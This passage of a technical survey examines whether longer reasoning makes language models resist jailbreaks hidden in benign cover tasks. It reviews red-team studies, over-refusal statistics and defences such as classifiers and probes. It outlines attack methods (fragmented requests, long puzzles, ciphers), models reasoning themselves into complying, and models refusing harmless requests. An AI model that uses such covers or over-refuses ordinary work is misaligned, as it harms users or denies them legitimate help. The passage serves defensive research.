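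The study does not report whether the model over-refused. That doesn't matter for arithmetic, but some of the improvement on harmful requests could have come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### Replications with open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the trace directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and asked for the answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

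Longer reasoning barely changed how often any model refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. Longer reasoning did help against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a document that the model has to process. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its system prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%.

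Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. The tasks also differed in where the model got its rule. The prompts in the injection test told the model not to follow other instructions in the document, much as OpenAI's arithmetic prompts told it to ignore the marked text. For a harmful request, the model had to rely on a rule learned in training. More reasoning may mainly help a model apply a rule already in its context. If so, deliberative alignment could work by getting the model to write such a rule into its reasoning trace.

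*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust, and differences in model size didn't account for this. If this hypothesis is right, a cover unlike the examples in a model's safety training would also reduce how much longer reasoning helps the model resist the attack.

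Wu and colleagues found a clearer decline in safety when the judge read the reasoning and not the answer. The safety score for harmful requests dropped by 20% to 40% as traces grew. A longer trace has more places for harmful content to appear, just as repeated attempts at an attack give it more chances to succeed. If each token had a 0.01% chance of being harmful (an invented figure), the chance that a trace contained something harmful would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the model became more willing to help, but it does matter when users can read the trace.

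### What the first token already predicts

All these experiments assume that a model uses its trace to decide whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested that assumption on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and, for most of the over-refusal analysis, 2,885 harmless ones. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

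The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply. They measured its success with AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, apparently with harmful and harmless prompts scored separately. The word at that position predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state. Most of this information appeared at the end of the prompt.

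A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because a probe could predict verdicts from the prompts even if the model always reached the right verdict by careful reasoning. The probe also reads the same internal state for all traces that begin with the same token after the same prompt, so it can't account for differences between them. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied those differences and found that answers varied more between traces than within them. The trace can therefore still determine the verdict in close cases, even if the prompt determines it in most.

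Ri and colleagues therefore also cut traces short. They took eight traces for each prompt, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each one, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of these answers that refuse, the continuation variance is the average of

4q(1 − q).

The score for disagreement among the eight answers is 0 when all agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the score would average 0.875. In all four models it was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, about what would result if one answer in 16 went against the others. It fell further as the researchers kept more of the trace.

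Ri and colleagues conclude from this that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of a trace. The measure by itself supports only the weaker claim that the answers at each cut agree with one another. The variance would be zero at both points even if every answer were a refusal after 20% of a trace and harmful help at the end. Comparing the majority answer at each cut with the final one would show whether the outcome changes.

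Changes of direction within the trace usually had little effect on the answer. In a sample of 500 prompts, between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. For 71% to 92% of the changes, the difference was not statistically significant. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. The few changes that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction that the text suggested, so a model's reasoning about safety can occasionally affect its answer.

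### Turning reasoning on

The most direct test in the study compares the same model with and without reasoning, using 32 responses per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. When it changed, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi mostly moved towards compliance, which reduced over-refusal but increased help with harmful requests. gpt-oss-20b moved towards refusal, with the opposite effects, so no model improved on both measures.

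In the decision scheme, reasoning mostly shifted these models' threshold for refusing and did little to improve their estimates of harm. Cutting the trace at different lengths gave similar results, and most of the models were more compliant with longer traces. Forcing a model to reason past the point where it would have stopped had little effect.

Ri and colleagues applied nine existing remedies to each of four models, and none reduced both harmful help and over-refusal in any model. One training method cut Qwen3-8B's harmful help from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%.

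The study didn't test attacks directly, because it never compared the same request with and without a cover or tuned a prompt to a model. But 2,000 of its harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak and already had adversarial wording, so its results aren't limited to plain requests. The researchers chose such prompts because the models refused most requests in the easier collections. They didn't use prompts with a long unrelated puzzle. With such a prompt, the model may not consider the request until late in the trace, and the first fifth could be entirely puzzle-solving. The models had at most about 20 billion parameters, and larger ones with more safety training may use their traces better.

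### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Training a model to reason can itself change how it refuses. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with their baseline chat models. Each reasoning model had learned by imitating written traces, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or by distillation (learning from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model).

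On a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled ones. The distilled models also refused 32.0% of harmless questions about everyday ethics, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. This figure was 82.7% for models that had imitated written traces and 15.8% for those trained by reinforcement learning.

The distilled models seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A change of threshold can't explain their results, since it would move refusals of both in the same direction. However, the two figures come from very different tests, and the ethics questions asked for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong", so a general decline in the models' ability to follow instructions could have contributed. The models that had imitated traces also refused about three quarters of ordinary questions about the news, which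 seems more like a sign that training damaged them than that it made them cautious.

Kini and colleagues suggest that reasoning training causes a broad drift away from the chat model's behavior. If z is the trace and y the answer, the total divergence between two models splits into two parts:

divergence in (z, y) = divergence in z + average divergence in y given z.

A model could therefore respond to any given trace exactly as before and still behave differently, because it now writes different traces. On the ethics questions, the models that had drifted furthest also refused the most. The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On prompts that tested for offensive language, the small distilled model had drifted slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning, but distilled models as a group stayed closer to the chat models' behavior.

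The comparison shows that a reasoning model can be less safe than its predecessor, as In and colleagues also found. It doesn't show that a shorter trace would make the model safer, because it didn't vary the length of reasoning.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares these studies with two from earlier sections. "Chosen" means the model decided how long to reason, "set" means the researchers decided, and "induced" means the prompt led the model to reason for longer.

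| Study | Subject of the reasoning | Trace length | Trained to reason about safety | Attack tuned to the model | Over-refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 and GPT-4o | Request and rules | Chosen | Yes | Mostly not | Refusals of harmless prompts | Better than GPT-4o on both measures for text |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Request, or a rule in the prompt | Set | Yes | In some tests | Not reported | More reasoning helps, except with ambiguous requests |
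| Wu and colleagues | Plain request | Set | Some models | No | Not reported | Almost no change in refusal |
| Ri and colleagues | Reworded request | Chosen, cut or extended | Varies | No | Refusals of 2,885 harmless prompts | One measure improves, the other worsens |
| Kini and colleagues | Request | Chosen | Not the main aim | No | Refusals of harmless ethics questions | Distilled models worse on both measures |
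| Fu and colleagues | Fragments and their combined goal | Set through effort | Probably | No | Tested with an added safety instruction | More effort helps |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* | Mostly the puzzle | Induced; effort set in one test | At least o4-mini | Yes | Not reported | Long puzzles succeed; effort makes no clear difference |

The meaning of a long trace depends on how its length is determined. When the model chooses the length, difficult prompts can produce both longer traces and more failures. When a prompt induces the length, the content changes along with the length. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting the length directly, but some traces then stop in the middle of a thought or continue after the model has finished.

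A model's training seems to affect refusal more than the length of its reasoning does. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse in both Ri's and Fu's experiments, whereas Qwen3 models became more likely to help in both Ri's and Mao's. The two research groups in each pair used different prompts and judges, so their agreement probably reflects the models rather than the tests. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-20b and deliberative alignment, which may be why the model's reasoning favors refusal. Reasoning also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless prompts in Ri and colleagues' tests, so part of the improvement that Fu and colleagues saw at higher reasoning effort could come from a greater tendency to refuse any prompt.

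Results are harder to compare when attackers tune their prompts against the model. Tuning keeps the prompts that get past the model's reasoning, including disguised requests that the model fails to detect however long it reasons. Longer reasoning could therefore help the same model refuse a fixed set of harmful prompts but barely help it refuse tuned ones.

### Before and after the model recognizes the harm

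The effect of further reasoning also depends on what the model has already worked out. Let a be the chance that a model that hasn't yet judged a request harmful does so in the next stretch of its trace, and let b be the chance that a model that has judged it harmful argues itself out of that view. If S₀ is the share of traces that start with a judgement of harm, the share after n stretches is

Sₙ = S* + (S₀ − S*) × (1 − a − b)^n, where S* = a / (a + b).

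With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, S* is 0.75. If the cake recipe is in fragments, so that no trace starts with the judgement, the share rises to 0.30 after one stretch and 0.59 after three, and continues toward 0.75. If the user asks for the recipe openly and every trace starts with the judgement, the share falls to 0.90 after one stretch and 0.80 after three, also approaching 0.75. With the same a and b, longer reasoning therefore makes the model safer when the recipe is in fragments and less safe when the user asks for it openly.

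This fits the contrast between two results from the previous section. Fu and colleagues hid the goal in fragments, and gpt-oss-20b missed the harm much less often at higher reasoning effort. Mao and colleagues used prompts whose risk the models usually noticed, and found that the models often reasoned their way to complying anyway. While a model works on an unrelated puzzle, a and b should both be close to zero, so the length of that work should matter only if it weakens the model's later judgement, as refusal dilution proposes.

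If training brings b close to zero, continuing to reason after recognizing harm adds little risk. In Fu and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b became less likely to override a recognized harm as reasoning effort increased. The values of a and b must also change during a trace, since Ri and colleagues found few meaningful changes of direction. But a study that reports only the total length of a trace combines reasoning before and after recognition, so it could find a rise, a fall or no effect, depending on its prompts.

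### An experiment to separate length, difficulty and disguise

The cake model could provide a cleaner test. Each prompt would contain an arithmetic puzzle followed by the baker's exercise, whose solution is a sponge cake recipe. Researchers would vary three things independently:

- Length: the puzzle leads to a short or a long trace.
- Difficulty: the model solves nearly all puzzles of one kind and only about half of the other, with traces of equal length.
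- Disguise: half the prompts include a sentence that says the solution is a sponge cake recipe, and are otherwise identical.

That makes eight combinations. Each would also need a harmless version in which the solution is a bread recipe the model is allowed to give. How often the model refuses the bread recipe would show whether a change in refusals came from better judgement or just a different threshold for refusing. The prompts should be fixed in advance and end with the same instructions. With 200 cake exercises per combination, each main comparison would set 800 responses against another 800, enough to measure a difference to within about five percentage points if the responses were independent.

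Refusal dilution predicts fewer refusals after long puzzles, even when the puzzles are easy and the extra sentence names the cake. Overload predicts fewer refusals after difficult puzzles than after easy ones of the same length. If disguise is the main cause, the extra sentence should restore refusal in every combination of length and difficulty. If the model keeps helping despite the sentence, competing objectives become a more likely explanation. The researchers could check this by asking for the recipe separately after the model has finished the arithmetic, when refusing would leave no other work undone.

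A second step would test whether the timing of recognition matters. The researchers would take traces in which the model names the cake, insert the same passage of harmless arithmetic just before or just after the sentence that names it, and let the model finish its reasoning and answer. Both versions would have the same length and content up to where the model resumes, so any difference in refusal would have to come from the order. The edited traces would be somewhat unnatural, so the researchers would also need to compare them with unedited traces of similar length.

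## Defences and what they cost

A defence against cover tasks can act before the model starts its trace, while it reasons, or when it answers. The best time depends on why the model fails. If reasoning leads a model to abandon a refusal, it should decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. That is too early if the model must decode a cipher or join fragments before the harm becomes apparent. Attention sharpening and the attention-head detector, both described earlier, act while the model reads the prompt. Deliberative alignment and Chain-of-Guardrail change what it writes in the trace.

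### Deciding before the trace

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with their reasoning turned on and off. Turning reasoning off cut attack success rates from 32.3–70.9% to 0.5–3.6% on StrongReject, a collection of 313 harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts have adversarial wording, the rates fell from 66.8–79.6% to 14.5–27.0%. But the models got much worse at mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 19.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a US competition, down from 50.0%.

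Their method, PreSafe, is meant to combine the refusals of a model without reasoning with the abilities of a model that has it:

1. The researchers give requests to a safer model, which can be the same model with reasoning off, and record which ones it refuses.
2. They train a small classifier to predict these decisions as a probability of refusal.
3. They average the reasoning model's internal states over the prompt, before any trace exists, and train an added layer to predict the classifier's probability from that average. This training also adjusts the model itself, so that its early states carry more information about whether to refuse.
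4. At the same time, they train the model to refuse harmful requests without writing a trace, and to reason as usual about harmless ones.
5. They remove the classifier and the added layer, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

Across six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, PreSafe lowered the attack success rate from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1% on StrongReject and from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8% on WildJailbreak. A different judge scored these tests, which partly explains the lower starting rates. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 50.0% to 46.0%, a difference of about one problem in 30.

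The added layer helped most against adversarial prompts. Without it, the rest of the training lowered this model's attack success rate from 66.0% to 11.2% on StrongReject, but only from 64.4% to 53.6% on WildJailbreak. With the layer, the rates were 5.4% on StrongReject and 18.8% on WildJailbreak.

PreSafe assumes that the trace undoes a refusal the model would otherwise have given, as in self-jailbreak. It seems less suited to covers that hide the harm until the model has done some work. The cake model would have to recognize a recipe in arithmetic it hasn't done yet to refuse the baker's exercise before writing anything. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b missed the harm in most fragmented requests, and a model deciding before its trace could fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained on requests of one or two sentences, some with a pretext such as a novel or a research project,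 and did not specifically test long puzzles or ciphers.

They also limited the length of the trace. In the data, safety fell as reasoning length grew, although the paper describes the result as a positive correlation between the two. On StrongReject, the attack success rate was highest with long traces, fell almost steadily as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to a handful, and was lowest with reasoning off. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only near zero.

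Thirty-two tokens is a sentence or two, so the WildJailbreak result fits what Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in a small model of the same kind, where the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. The result fits refusal dilution less well, because dilution should build up gradually. It may not extend beyond models trained on another model's traces. Kini and colleagues found such models to be much less safe than the chat models they came from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, became more likely to refuse with more reasoning.

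A developer can also leave the early decision to a separate guard model that reads only the prompt. Some guards reason in writing first, which is slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard that writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then compares them. A second guard, trained to do the same with 32 learned tokens that it processes in one pass, was 19.4 times as fast on single prompts and about as accurate.

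Such a guard can still have the same gaps in training as the model it protects. The fast guard, trained on one collection of prompts, had an F1 of 0.880 on test prompts from that collection but 0.704 on test prompts from a second one. A version trained on the second collection scored 0.837 on those same prompts. Covers can widen the gap. For example, Llama Guard 3 missed most requests that had a word hidden in Python code.

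### Recovering during the trace

A model that misses the harm at first can still refuse if it notices later. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this using their own mistakes. Earlier methods used flawed traces written in advance, which may not resemble the model's own errors, especially as those errors change during training.

In Self-ReSET, the model writes traces for the training prompts while a guard model labels each token as safe or unsafe. When two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe, the researchers cut the trace at the first one and store the prompt and what came before the cut. The model later continues from that point several times. It gets a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful continuations more likely. The store has a fixed size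 and drops its oldest entries, so the model practises on recent errors.

The training set had 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, all stated directly, so the jailbreak tests measured how well the training carried over to unfamiliar wording. On WildJailbreak, the share of safe responses rose from 48.1% to 91.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, from 48.8% to 94.6% for a similar Llama model, and from 56.0% to 95.1% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the stored errors, reached 70.5%, 87.8% and 82.8% respectively, so practising recovery from those errors added 7 to 21 points.

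In the earlier calculation, a model has a chance a of recognizing harm in each stretch of its trace and a chance b of arguing itself out of that view. This training should mainly raise a. If a rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and b stays at 0.1, the long-run share of traces in which the model judges the request harmful rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

Recovery was much weaker when the harm was hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues had two of the trained models continue from traces in which harmful intent entered gradually through harmless-looking steps. The models recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases, compared with 3% and 10.5% for the best rival methods. This may be partly because the guard selects the errors that models practise on, so they get no practice on errors it misses. Guards of this kind also need a trace that shows what the model is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026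 that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring.

### Better judgement or just more refusals

Lower attack success can come from better judgement or from a lower threshold for refusing any request. Chen and colleagues tested the same models on StrongReject and on 500 ordinary instructions, so their results can be used to tell the two apart. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with d′ calculated from the two refusal rates. SafeChain and R2D are earlier kinds of safety training for reasoning models.

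| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.0% | 4.0% | 1.3 |
| SafeChain | 45.2% | 9.6% | 1.2 |
| R2D | 83.7% | 38.2% | 1.3 |
| PreSafe | 94.6% | 11.4% | 2.8 |

R2D more than doubled refusals of harmful requests, but d′ barely changed, so the model refused more readily without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. PreSafe did improve this distinction, but it still refused about one in nine ordinary instructions, which is a lot for an assistant that people use every day. Over-refusal fell slightly in two of the six models.

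Zhang and colleagues tested a model of the same type on XSTest, the collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Training | Unsafe responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.9% | 8.8% | 51.9% |
| SafeChain | 40.4% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| STAR-1 | 25.0% | 26.4% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 29.5% | 4.8% | 50.2% |
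| Self-ReSET | 8.7% | 3.6% | 52.9% |

Self-ReSET produced the fewest unsafe responses and scored highest on mathematics, and only SafeChain refused fewer harmless prompts. Self-ReSET's reward probably explains much of its low refusal rate on harmless prompts, since refusing one earned no reward. Over-refusal still rose from 1.2% to 3.6% for Qwen3-8B.

SafeChain's measured effect on refusals of harmless prompts depended heavily on which prompts were tested. It increased refusals of ordinary instructions in one study and nearly eliminated refusals of harmless instructions that sound harmful in the other. Neither set of prompts was designed to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests inside puzzles, stories or codes, which matters most here. A model that refused every request written in cipher could still do well on both sets. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* revealed this problem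 by encoding harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones, and defences against cover tasks need the same check.

### Reading the request and the answer together

A solution to the baker's exercise might be four weights and a time, each labelled with a letter. A reader would need both the exercise and the solution to get a recipe, because the exercise alone is arithmetic and the solution alone could belong to any problem about mixtures.

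Suppose that, of 1,000 exchanges, 100 have a request about baking, 100 have an answer that lists weights and a heating time, and 10 have both. These 10 are the only cake recipes. A classifier that reads only requests or only answers has to block 90 harmless exchanges to stop the 10 recipes. A classifier that reads both can block just the 10.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with separate classifiers for requests and answers, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. An early prototype refused far too much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

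Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It checks the request, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces it, and can stop the answer partway. This defence doesn't depend on any one explanation of why the model complied, because it acts on what the exchange contains. The classifier has no task to finish, so competing objectives shouldn't affect it, but mismatched generalization still can, because the classifier also learns from a limited set of examples.

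To test the systems, Anthropic had people try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. The testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the earlier design and two in 226,000 against the new one.

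The rate halved, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. Two later systems that also read the whole exchange did well too, and the three systems together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the questions and the payments to testers changed between rounds.

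Reading the whole exchange took 50% more computation than the earlier design, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. If the cheap classifier costs C₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs C₂, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

C₁ + e × C₂.

The cheaper classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of using the expensive classifier on all traffic. The cheaper classifier can tolerate false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

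The final system replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations the protected model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines their scores. The errors of the probe and an external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, so the combination caught more attacks.

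A probe can also help when a model recognizes harm but complies anyway, because the probe can detect that recognition directly and trigger a refusal whatever the model goes on to write. Averaging its scores over a whole exchange would dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens at a time. Suppose each harmful token scores 6 and each harmless one scores −2. If 20 consecutive harmful tokens appear among 20,000 harmless ones, the overall average is about −1.99, but the highest 16-token average is 6.

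The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to that of the classifiers in the earlier design, not that of the protected model.

| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
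| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google paper also from January 2026, discusses the same arrangement and cites earlier evidence that a probe followed by a language model gets most of the language model's accuracy with little more computation than the probe alone.

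The final system ran for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without blocking anything, and would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as the refusal rate for harmless queries, down 87% from the original 0.38%. The technical paper defines it as the refusal rate for all queries, some of which were presumably harmful. In the paper's comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

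An average over all traffic also hides which users are most affected by refusals. If one query in 200 concerned the sciences these classifiers monitor, and all the refusals were among those queries, a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic would mean that 10% of those queries were refused. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

The testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system, but none that let them get detailed enough answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the classifiers work for weapons of mass destruction, but they cover only that subject. If a benign subtask hid a request for help with fraud or harassment, the only defences would be the model's own refusals and any other safeguards the developer had added.

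### Why a ban on puzzles or codes costs too much

A developer could avoid much of this work by refusing every prompt that contains a puzzle or a code. The developer would then be using the average risk of such prompts instead of estimating the risk of each request. If one coded prompt in 10,000 hides a harmful request, the ban refuses 9,999 harmless prompts for each harmful one it stops. In the decision scheme, p is 0.0001 for all of them, so refusing is worthwhile only if H is at least 9,999 times B. That might be true for help with a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely for most of what models refuse.

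The harmless prompts include a lot of ordinary work. Programmers handle Base64 when they work with email attachments, teachers write riddles and word problems, and security staff decode suspicious messages to find out what they do. Many scientists state their questions in mathematical notation. A ban would treat these users the way Claude v1.3 treated harmless role-plays and Llama 3.1 8B treated harmless requests announced as encoded.

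Anthropic's recent restrictions on certain topics show how a defence can also affect harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company set them cautiously in June, expecting them to catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm.

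Safeguards can also lower a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September, are the same model with different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's results, cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

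Verifying users can reduce refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Verification helps because a model can't tell from the prompt whether a user's professional claim is true, however long it reasons. It doesn't help an unverified student with an honest question.

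### What the newest models resist

Developers' recent reports suggest that resistance is still improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) tests fixed jailbreak prompts separately from multi-turn attacks. OpenAI published new results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7. According to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, both models resisted adaptive multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safe refusal on prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, up from 0.954.

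The equal budgets make this comparison fairer than some older ones. OpenAI also trained the new models to consider earlier conversation when looking for risks that a single prompt doesn't reveal, which should help against requests split into harmless-looking parts. But an overall jailbreak score can't show whether the models are still especially vulnerable to puzzles, codes or stories.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports no critical-severity jailbreak of the safeguards and acknowledges that they block some harmless uses. paddo adds that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack got its answer from the weaker model that takes over when the safeguards trigger. Passing suspicious requests to a weaker model may therefore limit the damage from a successful attack, and it inconveniences harmless users less than a refusal would.

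These results describe models and classifiers working together, which can hide a failure in one of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November and published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on December 2. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along, so a test of the complete product would have missed the problem.

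If a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%, both fail on 0.5%, provided their errors are independent. If the model stops refusing altogether, the combined rate rises to 5%. A benign cover can also make the errors overlap, because a request that the model can't recognize as harmful may be just as hard for the classifier to recognize. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, the combined rate is again 5%, the same as with the classifier alone.
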